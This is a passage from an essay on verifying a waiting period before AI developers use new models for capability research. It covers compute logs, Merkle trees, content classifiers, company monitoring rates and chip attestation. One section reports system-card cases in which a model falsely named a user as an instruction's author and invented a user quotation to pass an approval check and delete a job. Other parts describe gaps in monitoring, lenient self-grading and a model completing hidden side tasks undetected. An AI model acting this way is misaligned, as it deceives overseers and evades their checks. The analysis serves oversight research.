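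These links work only for jobs that an agent starts. If a researcher asks the new model for advice and then starts the experiment, the auditor needs the transcript to see the connection. The model's name is also just a label that the developer has chosen, so even a balanced account can't show that an entry labelled m5 ran on m5's weights. To establish that, the verifier needs evidence from the hardware or has to rerun the job.

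Lifland still considers this kind of accounting necessary, or at least highly desirable, for checking a delay on internal use. Without it, a developer could break the rule on chips that the auditor doesn't monitor. Rules that require safeguards have the same weakness, because a developer could switch the safeguards off on those chips.

An auditor could use the same log to check several rules. elifland and romeo compare a cap on the share of computing used for capability research with a delay before companies may use new models for that research. They rate the cap as similar to the delay or slightly better and, leaving politics aside, would ideally combine the two. The cap would slow research immediately, while the delay would have more effect in the long term. An auditor who had already classified every job for the cap would mainly need to add which model each job used to check the delay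 as well.

### What an error of 6 percent leaves room for

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic scheme is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies will have a strong motive to cheat once the limit slows their progress. They estimate that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent, even under significant pressure to cheat.

They list seven loopholes, and their diagram places five at the stage where jobs enter the log. The other two are outside compute and misclassified capability work. Counting the developer's own chips reveals neither, because the count doesn't include outside compute, and misclassified work is logged with the correct hours under the wrong label.

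If the 6 percent error is a share of the fleet, it amounts to 12,000 of the 200,000 chips, or about 4 million chip-hours over 14 days. Some of that error would come from honest misjudgements, so it doesn't imply that 12,000 chips are secretly running the new model, but the estimate doesn't rule that out either. As with misclassified jobs, such an error matters less under a cap than under an outright ban. A company that reported using 15 percent for capability research, the cap Dean and Larsen use to estimate the slowdown, might actually be using 21 percent, which is still far below 64 percent.

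Researchers can do a lot with much less computing. Scher's figure that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less than eight H100s comes from Barnett's 2025 paper. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and used the paper that introduced each one to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the capacity of the hardware. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came out of experiments on a machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

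At eight chips each, 12,000 H100s could support 1,500 separate projects at once. This comparison is crude, since few research groups have that many good ideas to pursue, but it shows why an error that looks small on a chart can still hide a substantial research programme.

Barnett's figures probably understate how much computing research takes, because the papers leave out many failed experiments and other teams often did the large-scale tests later. The sample also covers only methods in two openly published model families, and closed companies such as Anthropic may work differently. But researchers with less computing would probably use it more efficiently, so the figures aren't a minimum. Barnett also found that the capacity of the hardware used to develop new innovations was roughly doubling each year, and projected a median of about 1,000 H100s by 2028. If that holds, 12,000 chips could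 support 12 typical projects instead of 1,500.

The stronger objection is that the results of small experiments are often misleading. Scher cites industry practitioners who report that many ideas look good on a small scale and then fail on a large one. A covert group with eight chips might find a promising idea but would not know whether it was worth using in a frontier model. To find out, it would need many more chips, which would make its work easier to detect.

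How far does a hidden 6 percent go, then? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If capability research ran on 6 percent of a company's computing instead of 64 percent, with the same amount of labour, the formula gives a speed of (6/64)^0.45, or about a third of the original. Progress would therefore slow by only about two thirds even though computing fell by more than nine tenths. The formula is rough, and a covert project would struggle to employ a company's whole research staff. However, AI agents could supply some of the missing labour, and under a waiting period the new model itself would be that labour.

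The need for large experiments therefore helps enforce a long ban more than a short wait. A covert group can never openly test its idea at scale under a permanent ban, but after a 14-day wait the developer may legally run large experiments, and it may run them even earlier with the old model. The computing needed to prove an idea therefore offers little reassurance when the rule concerns who came up with it.

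### Chips outside the account

Scher considers the risk of secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions. Their owners could use them to run AI models that think up ideas and write the code, and to test those ideas. At present, most AI research needs human experts as well as chips, and the experts may reveal a secret project. Once models can do the research, Scher argues, a covert project will need only the chips.

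Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors can account for all of a developer's computing by searching for buildings. A search might find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but smaller ones are too easy to build secretly or to conceal among other computers. They would rather track chips from the factory, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. This helps with new chips, but millions of others had already left the factories by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central effort to track them. Scher is not aware of any method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world.

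Large sites are easier to account for, and Barnett (2026) reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power. But some chips are smuggled to their owners without the formal records that investigators would normally follow. Governments might also stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. An auditor hired by one company can do little about these problems.

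A company under a 14-day pledge has less to gain from a secret data centre than a state has from a hidden weapons programme. The company would be making a large investment for at most two extra weeks with a model, and builders, suppliers and technicians would all know about the site. Rented chips seem a more realistic gap in the accounting, because they belong to another company and a complete count of the developer's own chips would miss them.

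Renting outside computing leaves traces. Scher suggests that governments could use financial intelligence to detect rentals, and the cloud provider knows which account used its machines. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, derive a way to detect customers who split or alter their computing jobs to avoid regulation, based on realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can see. Providers would still have to share what they find, and somebody would have to connect the customer's account with the developer. A regulator can demand such records, but a private auditor usually can't. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state in each disclosure that they are not doing capability research on outside chips. This wouldn't prove that no such research took place, but it would make a later discovery more damaging.

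Scher also suggests looking for the results of hidden computing. A covert group would want to apply its discoveries to a large training run, and the clusters big enough for that are likely to be monitored. Inspectors could therefore review the code of every large run for undeclared methods. This makes sense during a halt to capability research, when any important new method is suspicious. It is much weaker during a waiting period, when people and older models may continue to invent methods, because inspectors couldn't tell who or what had invented an unfamiliar one.

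A hidden data centre can run the new model only if someone can get a copy of the weights there, but the weights of the leading open models take up only about one terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett also thinks it may be impossible to prove to a rival that no copies of a known model remain. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to stop the weights from leaving the data centre and closely monitoring everything inside. If the developer could show that the weights had never left since the end of training, the verifier would only need to account for the chips that could access them there.

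## Logging what the model was asked to do

Even after accounting for every chip that could run the new weights, the verifier still has to find out what people and agents asked the new model to do. The developer's record of this is the inference log. To be useful under a waiting period, each entry would need to include the requester's name, the exact model version, the time, the full prompt and the model's output. If the model worked as an agent, the entry would also need to include its tool calls (the commands it gave to other software) and links to any jobs it launched.

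Most of these fields don't record the content of a request, so they are enough to total the compute used but not to apply a purpose test. Say an engineer makes two requests on the fifth day, each for a program that filters training data. Each request goes to the new model, uses 40,000 tokens and launches a test job on eight chips. One filter removes instructions for making nerve agents, and the other removes text that lowers the next model's scores in mathematics. Anthropic's pledge permits the first and forbids the second, but the two log entries differ only in the content of the requests.

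*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on how rival states could check each other's data centres, also concludes that the verifier needs evidence about individual workloads. It treats the use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect, and argues that a system that could catch this could also catch unapproved models and secret training. Totals such as the share of computing spent on training would reveal little about any of these violations.

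Sometimes even the content of a request doesn't show whether the work was prohibited. If the prompt is "make this function run faster", the reader has to know which project the function belongs to. Agents add to the difficulty. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that an internal AI system may call other AI systems, modify the code they depend on and launch training runs, so no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. The paper also contrasts customers, whose access companies meter and log, with employees, who can sometimes change a model's standing instructions and connect it to other tools. A developer may therefore have better records of its customers' use than of its own.

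### Hash chains and Merkle trees

If a developer commits to its log by hashing the whole file, the verifier needs the whole file to check one entry. Cryptographers have two standard ways of building the hash from individual entries instead. Take a log with four entries, e1 to e4, where H(x) is the hash of x and x‖y is x followed by y.

In a hash chain, each hash covers a new entry together with the previous hash:

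h1 = H(e1)
h2 = H(h1‖e2)
h3 = H(h2‖e3)
h4 = H(h3‖e4)

The developer gives h4 to the verifier. If someone later alters or deletes e2, that changes h2, and therefore h3 and h4, so the log no longer matches the verifier's copy of h4. A chain suits a growing log because each new entry needs only one more hash. But to check e2 against h4, the verifier also has to see e3 and e4, and in a log with a million entries it might have to see most of the file.

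A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines the hashes in pairs instead:

a = H(e1), b = H(e2), c = H(e3), d = H(e4)
p = H(a‖b), q = H(c‖d)
root = H(p‖q)

The verifier now holds only the root. If it asks for e3, the developer hands over e3 with the hashes d and p. The verifier computes c from e3, then q from c and d, then the root from p and q, and compares the result with the root it already has. This checks e3 without the verifier reading the other three entries. For a log of about a million entries, 20 hashes are enough to check any one entry, so the verifier can check entries at random while the rest stay confidential.

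The developer can rewrite the log until it hands over the root. If the verifier receives a new root every hour, the developer has at most an hour to alter an incriminating entry, rather than the two weeks it would have if it sent a single root at the end of the waiting period.

Scher suggests applying similar methods to more than prompts. A company could keep a cryptographically signed ledger of its code, which inspectors could audit later. It could also keep meeting notes, code changes and records of computing, and disclose some of them on request. Inspectors could compare these with visible results such as product releases. Scher expects companies to accept this more readily than having resident auditors, but considers it weaker evidence.

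A hash mismatch does not prove cheating. The working draft points out that it could also come from a random hardware error or a fault in the checking software. If a cheater can always blame a malfunction, the risk of exposure won't deter cheating, but an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

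### Entries that were never written

Like a single hash, neither structure can show that a log is complete. If the developer runs four jobs and logs only three, every check on the three-entry tree will succeed. Numbering the entries doesn't help if the fourth job never received a number.

Gaps like this can arise by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, a regular public assessment of the dangers of its models. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated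 about 133 million exchanges.

According to a commentary titled *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), the classifiers' warnings went unrecorded, but Anthropic had kept the conversations and made up for the gap by later scanning them with another model, Claude Sonnet 5. The logging failure is still a worrying precedent for a waiting period, because the setting that turned off the logging was designed for internal use, which is what the pledge restricts. Anthropic also took eleven months to correct the fault, even though it had every reason to want to find it.

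To detect an entry missing from the log, a verifier needs another measure of what the chips did, such as their total hours of use or the traffic that outside devices record on the cables.

### Screening the log for capability research

People can't read a large developer's whole log. According to the working draft, a verification system would have to screen millions of workloads a day even if it sampled them sparsely. Classifiers therefore screen most of the log, using each workload's prompt, tool calls and output to estimate whether the work is in a forbidden category. Anything suspicious goes to a more capable model, and people review whatever still looks suspicious after that.

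Many AI companies already screen their traffic this way for uses they prohibit. Scher judges that adding AI research to the list would be "a small difficulty", but that proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring is comprehensive would be a large one. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so the inspectors would need evidence beyond the developer's word that virtually every cluster able to run it sends its transcripts to the classifier.

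Anthropic has already taken a version of the small step, though for its customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the technical report released with the model in June, describes classifiers that detect attempts to accelerate frontier AI development. They target work such as building pretraining systems, spreading training across many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards.

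Willison (2026) quotes the original description of this safeguard, which said that it would not be visible to users and that Fable 5 would become less effective at such tasks instead of falling back to a different model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made the safeguard visible after researchers complained. Flagged requests then went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and programmers using Fable 5 through its API received a reason.

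An internal waiting period needs much the same arrangement, in which capability research goes to the old model and permitted work goes to the new one. During the dispute, Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, made the related proposal that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it.

However, the customer classifiers would probably miss much of what the pledge forbids. Anthropic designed them to be narrow and says they should not affect the vast majority of AI research. The pledge covers any research aimed at more capable models, including the filter that raises scores in mathematics. A broader classifier would have to classify research that concerns both safety and capability, where even experts disagree about the correct answer.

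No developer seems to have published accuracy figures for a classifier of AI research content. The two most important figures would be recall, the share of forbidden requests that the classifier catches, and precision, the share of flagged requests that are forbidden. Anthropic says it prioritized robustness and coverage so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and that it would improve precision afterwards. That suggests a fair number of false alarms, which would take up an auditor's time. Even good figures for customers' requests might not apply to employees' requests, because employees work on unreleased projects and write for colleagues and tools that already have the context.

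### What Anthropic and OpenAI monitor internally

Both companies published accounts of their internal monitoring in 2026. These accounts mainly describe searching for models that misbehave, for example by stealing data or evading restrictions. Monitoring of this kind would not flag a model that follows the company's instructions to do capability research during a waiting period.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report already had sections on monitoring employees' use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and proposed changes to shared code. The monitoring of Claude Code is "offline", meaning that a model reads transcripts afterwards and does not block anything. The security blog rud.is (2026) reproduces the rates from the August report. "Extended thinking" in the table is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

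| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended thinking from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

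Roughly half of the text from agent software eventually passes through a monitor that reads both prompt and output. A second stage removes false alarms and sends about 50 agent sessions a week to human researchers, or about 100 over a 14-day waiting period.

These rates are low where an auditor would most need coverage to test purpose. The two monitors with output-only access can't see the prompt, where the requester is most likely to have explained what the work is for. If a researcher asked the new model for advice in an ordinary conversation without tools, the exchange would probably fall into the last row, where the monitor reads about one in 5,000. Anthropic may have stored the transcripts that the monitor skipped. If so, an auditor could still screen them later for something other than what the monitor checks for.

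rud.is adds that the monitoring doesn't reach all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it, which Anthropic describes only in the unredacted report. Anthropic has since worked on such gaps, or at least on some of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that offline monitoring now covers "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A verifier would still want to know about the uses outside "most", and about employees who do it on purpose.

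OpenAI changed its monitoring in August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and signs that its unreleased model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced monitoring of all agentic uses of Astra, including during training and evaluation. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on their reinforcement learning. That monitoring had not covered all training and inference with tools.

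In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The requirement covers all Astra inference that involves tools. As at Anthropic, the strictest monitoring therefore applies to agents, which a researcher who only wants ideas from the model does not need.

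OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the inference being monitored. At that rate, a developer running its new model on 5,000 chips would need about 1,000 more to monitor it. Searching for prohibited research might take more or less computing, but the estimate suggests that a wealthy company could afford to screen everything one model does for two weeks.

For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February report, Anthropic shared a nonpublic document that included some results of monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating the company's research. But a reviewer who sees only some of the results can't check for missing entries. Companies also have reasons to withhold details. Anthropic redacted parts of its risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it expected them to increase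 the risk of misuse or reveal sensitive commercial information. A verifier needs to know the monitoring's weak points to judge it, but describing them also helps people who want to evade it.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that 15 rest on technology already in commercial use. But these 15 are ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates, and the paper rates none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The paper also considers the threat of a company that lies about which model it is running. These tools are designed mainly to help the company watch its users, but under a waiting period the conduct in question is the company's own.

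### Disguised work and unreliable readers

Even complete transcripts can mislead a classifier. Scher warns that users or AI models might disguise forbidden research as permitted work, much as people trick chatbots into answering harmful questions. Giving a project a misleading name takes less effort. Under the working draft, the developer could attach labels describing each piece of recorded traffic, but these would count only as the developer's claims.

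AI agents can also put false information in the log without anyone at the company intending it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a case in which a user told the model to "post" a code review. An agent working under Fable 5.1 refused to post it without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 then started another agent with an instruction that falsely named the user as the author of both the instruction and the review. In another case, the model invented a quotation from the user to pass an approval check, so that it could delete a job and free up computing power for an experiment.

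Anthropic found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, and a safeguard blocked the instruction in the first case. The cases still matter for a verifier because an accurate log of that instruction would have listed the wrong requester. To find out who asked for a piece of work and why, an auditor may have to trace it back through several agents to something a person typed.

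A further weakness is that Anthropic's internal monitors are Claude models that read the work of other Claude models. The same system card reports that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. But the August monitors were older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.8. Older monitors have a different problem, since in some tests Mythos 5.1 was better than every other model at completing a secret side task without detection. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor.

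The developer's control over the model may matter more than any bias in it. The developer writes the classifier's instructions, sets the alarm threshold and decides which transcripts it receives. Scher raises similar concerns about using AI to review a company's code, where inspectors would have to confirm that the right review happens every time, and that the reviewing model can't be tricked and isn't sabotaging the process. A verifier could use its own classifier, but the developer would then have to let that classifier read the transcripts.

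### Reading the log without exposing it

Those transcripts contain research plans, unreleased code and personal details about employees. One way to protect them is to show outsiders only summaries. Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool that produces such summaries, in December 2024. A Claude model extracts the main features of each conversation, and the tool groups similar conversations together. Claude then writes a description of each group that leaves out private details, and the tool discards groups with too few conversations or users. Analysts can study what people use the model for without opening individual conversations. Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the kinds of work people do with Claude.

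Summaries of this kind work well for studying common uses but poorly for checking compliance with a ban. They omit small groups of conversations to protect individuals, so they would also omit an afternoon of forbidden research by one team. A developer's records would contain many legitimate conversations about AI research, and a group described as "improving training code" might mix safety work with capability work.

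Under Scher's proposal for code review, an automated reviewer would read everything but report only individual findings that bear on compliance, for example that a piece of code implements a new training algorithm. Inspectors would learn that a violation had probably occurred without seeing how the algorithm worked. They would have to trust the reviewer much more than readers of an ordinary summary trust its author, because they could not see what the reviewer had left out.

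Some records may not survive until the audit. Dean and Larsen's scheme already leaves out transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep them, and Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs does. If a developer deletes a transcript after committing to it, the verifier still has the hash but can't read the transcript or tell whether the deletion was routine or meant to hide something. Internal work is easier to handle than customer traffic because the developer is the customer and can choose to keep the transcripts. A rule would have to require this before the waiting period begins and specify how long the developer must keep them.

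## Trusted hardware and signed statements about workloads

The developer chooses the model name in a log entry, so the name can't show which weights were on the chips. The chips themselves may be able to provide this evidence. Baker and colleagues list NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google among the designers that have built or announced chips with confidential computing. Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and even from the machine's owner. A chip with this feature can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about the code it is running.

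### How a chip signs a statement

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* outlines the procedure for the company's Blackwell chips. Remote attestation generally works like this:

1. During manufacture, the maker fuses a secret signing key into the chip. Software, firmware and the host computer never see it. The maker also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures but not to forge them.
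2. When the machine starts, a feature called secure boot allows only approved system software to load. The chip then "measures" what it has loaded by computing hashes of the code and settings.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reply with an old report.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and the random number. The machine's main processor, from Intel or AMD, contributes measurements of its own.
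5. The verifier uses the maker's certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed the report, and compares the measurements with a list of known-good values.

NVIDIA runs a service that performs the last step for its customers. NVIDIA says that with one of its software packages, a model can stay encrypted until the machine passes, and a separate service then releases the decryption key into protected memory.

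The exchange typically happens once, at startup, so it neither slows down nor records later requests. A verifier who wants to know what a machine did on the fifth day of a waiting period therefore needs evidence beyond a valid report from the first day.

### What the signature covers

A valid attestation report shows that a genuine chip started with known software. It doesn't necessarily identify the model, because the machine may decrypt the weights only after the check. To identify the model, the approved software would have to hash the weights it loads and include that hash in data the chip signs. Ansari's *Beyond Training* describes a certificate for each output that ties it to the input, the weights and the configuration of the trusted execution environment. An auditor could use these certificates to confirm that a job logged under the old model ran on that model.

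The value of a signature also depends on who holds the key. Anthropic already signs the blocks of reasoning that Claude produces, so that its servers can recognise them when a customer sends them back. Ansari does not count these signatures as proof of origin that a third party could verify. Anthropic makes them itself, so they would be poor evidence in a dispute about its conduct. A key that NVIDIA has fused into a chip is more useful, because Anthropic can't use it to sign statements of its choosing.

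Even a perfect certificate covers only the machine that issued it. If another copy of the new weights ran on chips without attestation, the first machine's signed statements would all still be true. The certificate also doesn't show what the work was for, so a data filter written for safety and one written for capability would have equally valid certificates. To tell the two apart, the auditor would have to read the prompts, with some assurance from the certificate that they were the real ones.

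The commercial products also address a different kind of distrust, since they protect a model's owner from whoever runs the data centre. In October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by other companies, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA says AI labs using it "operate and verify the environment themselves". During a waiting period, however, the lab has to convince outsiders, who gain little if the lab alone chooses the software and checks the reports. An auditor would have to approve the software and receive the reports directly. Baker and colleagues note that the chip's maker usually decides which system software the chip accepts, but that it may be feasible to transfer this authority to the verifier.

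### From single statements to a complete record

To support a claim that a model was not used for prohibited work, the chips would have to sign a statement about every job, and the developer must not be able to withhold any of these statements. Baker and colleagues sketch such a system, based on "comprehensive workload certificates".

When the developer loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. The chip's system software checks this declaration against the code and data that pass through the chip. It can then test whether the job complies with the rule, or sign a record for the verifier to test later. The scheme depends on permanent secure boot, which stops the developer from switching off the software that writes the certificates, or at least from doing so without leaving evidence.

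The system also needs a way to reveal missing certificates, and Baker and colleagues give several options. A chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that only the approved software can change. If the count is 501 and the developer hands over 500 certificates, one is missing. Alternatively, each certificate could include the computing time its job used, and these times would have to add up to the known total of chip-hours. Chips could also send their certificates to the verifier and restrict their own functions if they received no confirmation.

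Several parts of this design don't exist yet. Owners can often disable secure boot on today's hardware. A firmware update could probably remove that option, but earlier attempts by hardware vendors had exploitable flaws. The verifier could look for gaps by sending queries at random times or comparing the reports with electricity meter readings. A cluster might also contain chips that don't follow the protocol, so the compliant ones would have to check their neighbours.

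The hardest part may be recognising the model, because the system software has to work out which numbers in memory are the weights even if the developer has disguised them. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. Recognising the model matters a great deal for a waiting period, where the main question is whether the weights are the new ones.

### Receipts that add up

Petrie and colleagues would leave less of this to the AI chip. Their design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), adds a guarantee processor between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to all the data and instructions that pass between them. Both chips sit in a tamper-proof enclosure that erases their secret keys if anyone tries to open it.

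The guarantee processor issues a signed receipt for each piece of work, recording which data the chip processed and how. Receipts from different devices can then be combined into a higher-level receipt that reveals less detail. If devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations to a result, the higher-level receipt could state only that the result took X + Y + Z operations, or only that it took fewer than some limit L.

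To prove a negative claim, the developer would collect receipts for everything its data centres did, then show that none of the work was prohibited and that the operations add up to the data centres' full capacity. The guarantee processor could also certify that a chip was idle or offline. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a company that runs simulations and wants to prove that a set of chips did no AI work during a particular month.

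Two other functions would be useful during a waiting period. Devices could log where they send data and encrypt that data so that only the intended device can read it. A developer could then prove that a model's weights had only ever been on a certain set of devices, which would narrow the search for hidden copies if the weights had been inside the system since training. The owner could also make a "binding commitment", a rule for its own devices that it can't revoke for a fixed time and that outsiders can verify is in place.

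A device can enforce such a rule only if the rule is technically precise. "Do not run these weights for 14 days" might be precise enough, but "do not use them for capability research" would not be, because the guarantee processor cannot reliably recognise capability research. When a claim can't be checked automatically, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting a representative of the verifier inspect the detailed receipts in a controlled room and take away only what they remember. Anthropic's pledge would probably require this kind of inspection for much of the new model's work.

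Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support less sophisticated rules. They also think early devices would need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of where the devices are. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much performance an AI chip loses when a second processor mediates everything it sends and receives.

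### Chips that run only approved models

A chip could refuse to run disallowed models instead of recording which model ran. Scher considers lists of approved models, lists of prohibited models and limits on model size. Nobody can yet reliably show that a model is unable to do prohibited research, so Scher thinks a list of approved models makes more sense than a list of prohibited ones. A model might qualify for approval because its developer removed the relevant knowledge, trained it to refuse such work, or tested it and found that it couldn't do it. None of these methods is currently robust. The chips would also have to attest to the model's identity, which is difficult because today's hardware and software are proprietary.

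The closest precedent Scher finds is digital rights management, which uses cryptographic checks to stop people from using films or software in ways the seller hasn't approved. Its poor track record is worrying because trusted hardware also has to restrain the person who holds the device. But the comparison may be too pessimistic for a waiting period. Copies of a film can spread everywhere once one person breaks its protection, whereas a developer would have to break the locks on its own chips, which an auditor can inspect for signs of tampering.

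A lock may be too blunt for Anthropic's pledge because the pledge lets the new model do safety and security work from the first day, so at least some chips have to accept it. The developer could reserve separate chips for that work, but locking the others wouldn't show what the new model did on the reserved ones. annawang's rule is easier to enforce with a lock because the rule allows the new checkpoint to do little except safety testing.

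Locks could also help with hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues describe tamper-proof chips that need regular confirmation from the verifier and become useless without it, even at a site the verifier doesn't know about. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells a product that turns processor features on and off in a similar way.

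Whoever issues the licences can cripple another party's computing. Baker and colleagues suggest avoiding this by having a known set of the developer's own chips approve the licences while the verifier monitors their communications. The verifier would see every approval but couldn't refuse any. A company might accept this arrangement from an auditor, and a state would find it easier to accept than one that let a foreign party shut down its computing.

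### What exists in 2026

Ansari assessed these technologies in two 2026 papers, one on hardware in April and one on inference in September. The September paper defines "near-term" as roughly two to three years away and "requires R&D" as roughly five to ten. The April paper uses the same labels but bases them on technical maturity, so "requires R&D" means plausible but without a working prototype.

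| Technology | Rating | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation that inference ran in a trusted execution environment | Near-term | September |
| Signed certificate for every output | Requires R&D | September |
| Attestation of AI workloads that is strong enough for regulation | Requires R&D | April |
| Claims backed by flexHEGs | Requires R&D | April |
| Licences that a chip needs in order to work | Near-term on existing commercial hardware; requires R&D against strong adversaries | April |

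The September paper also tests each technology against twelve combinations of adversary type, from end users to developers, and skill, at three levels. Attested inference is adequate against two of the twelve and partly adequate against six. Certificates for every output are not fully adequate against any. Ansari thinks companies' product decisions, rather than missing technology, are holding back attested inference.

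NVIDIA's confidential computing has a mode that protects eight H100 or H200 chips together, but it leaves the fast links between them unencrypted. On the newer Blackwell systems, up to eight chips can work together with those links encrypted. In April, Ansari called scale the central limitation because confidential computing on AI chips did not support work spread across several of them. That description came from Petrie and colleagues' report of a year earlier and was already out of date, since NVIDIA had released the H100 and H200 mode by then.

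In January 2026, NVIDIA announced confidential computing for a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, with availability planned for the second half of the year (CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026)). The rack places 72 AI chips, 36 main processors and the links between them in one protected domain. Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave are among the cloud providers adopting it, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*.

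For a rule about inference, this removes much of the objection about scale, because one copy of a large model can fit on eight chips or in a single rack. Training is harder, since a large run may use thousands of chips. A developer with 200,000 chips would also have about 2,800 such racks to attest. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, presented the company's approach to multi-machine systems at a conference in June. They listed remaining problems, including inconsistent implementations, gaps in the standards, and the difficulty of binding separate components together so that nobody can substitute one for another.

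The slowdown from confidential computing looks tolerable. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal speed. In its own tests with the open model Qwen 3.5, confidential computing reduced tokens per second per chip by between 1.0 and 7.5 percent, depending on the workload. At 5 percent, a fleet of 200,000 chips would lose the equivalent of 10,000. However, NVIDIA measured inference, and additional software that signs a certificate for every job would presumably slow the chips further.

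Leading developers don't appear to offer confidential inference to their customers yet. Ansari examined company documentation as of 22 May 2026 and found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents it. Google and Amazon sell protected machines through their cloud businesses, but not as part of the services through which customers use the models. NVIDIA says that Apple is adopting its technology for the servers behind Apple Intelligence, and that SpaceXAI and Dell now use it to protect model weights on customers' premises. Both uses are meant to protect weights or customers' data, and neither concerns a company's internal research.

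A developer could use confidential computing internally without documenting it, and Anthropic has at least some experience with the technology. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. Such an evaluation is a short, agreed test, whereas verifying a waiting period would require the same assurance about everything the developer's chips did over two weeks.

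### Can the verifier trust the chip?

Researchers have published attacks that break deployed trusted execution environments through physical access, and makers such as Intel and AMD have responded that their products aren't designed to withstand such attacks. That level of protection may be enough for a customer who rents machines in a guarded data centre. But the developer or its cloud provider has physical access to the machines throughout a waiting period, so the verifier would also need tamper-evident cameras or random inspections.

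Baker and colleagues describe the wider record of hardware security as mixed at best. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the protections of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Some products have improved. An up-to-date iPhone, for example, is much harder to break into now than in the early 2010s. But AI chips have to be fast and reach the market quickly, and security can slow down both the chips and their release. A flaw in the silicon usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

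Rival states also have reason to distrust each other's chipmakers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's working draft, assumes in the worst case that a government and all its domestic companies are working together to deceive the other side. An attestation is then only as trustworthy as the chip's maker, which may be part of the deception. China could rely on NVIDIA's certificate only if it believed that the US government had never persuaded NVIDIA to sign something false or build in a hidden weakness. The United States would have the same problem with a chip from Huawei.

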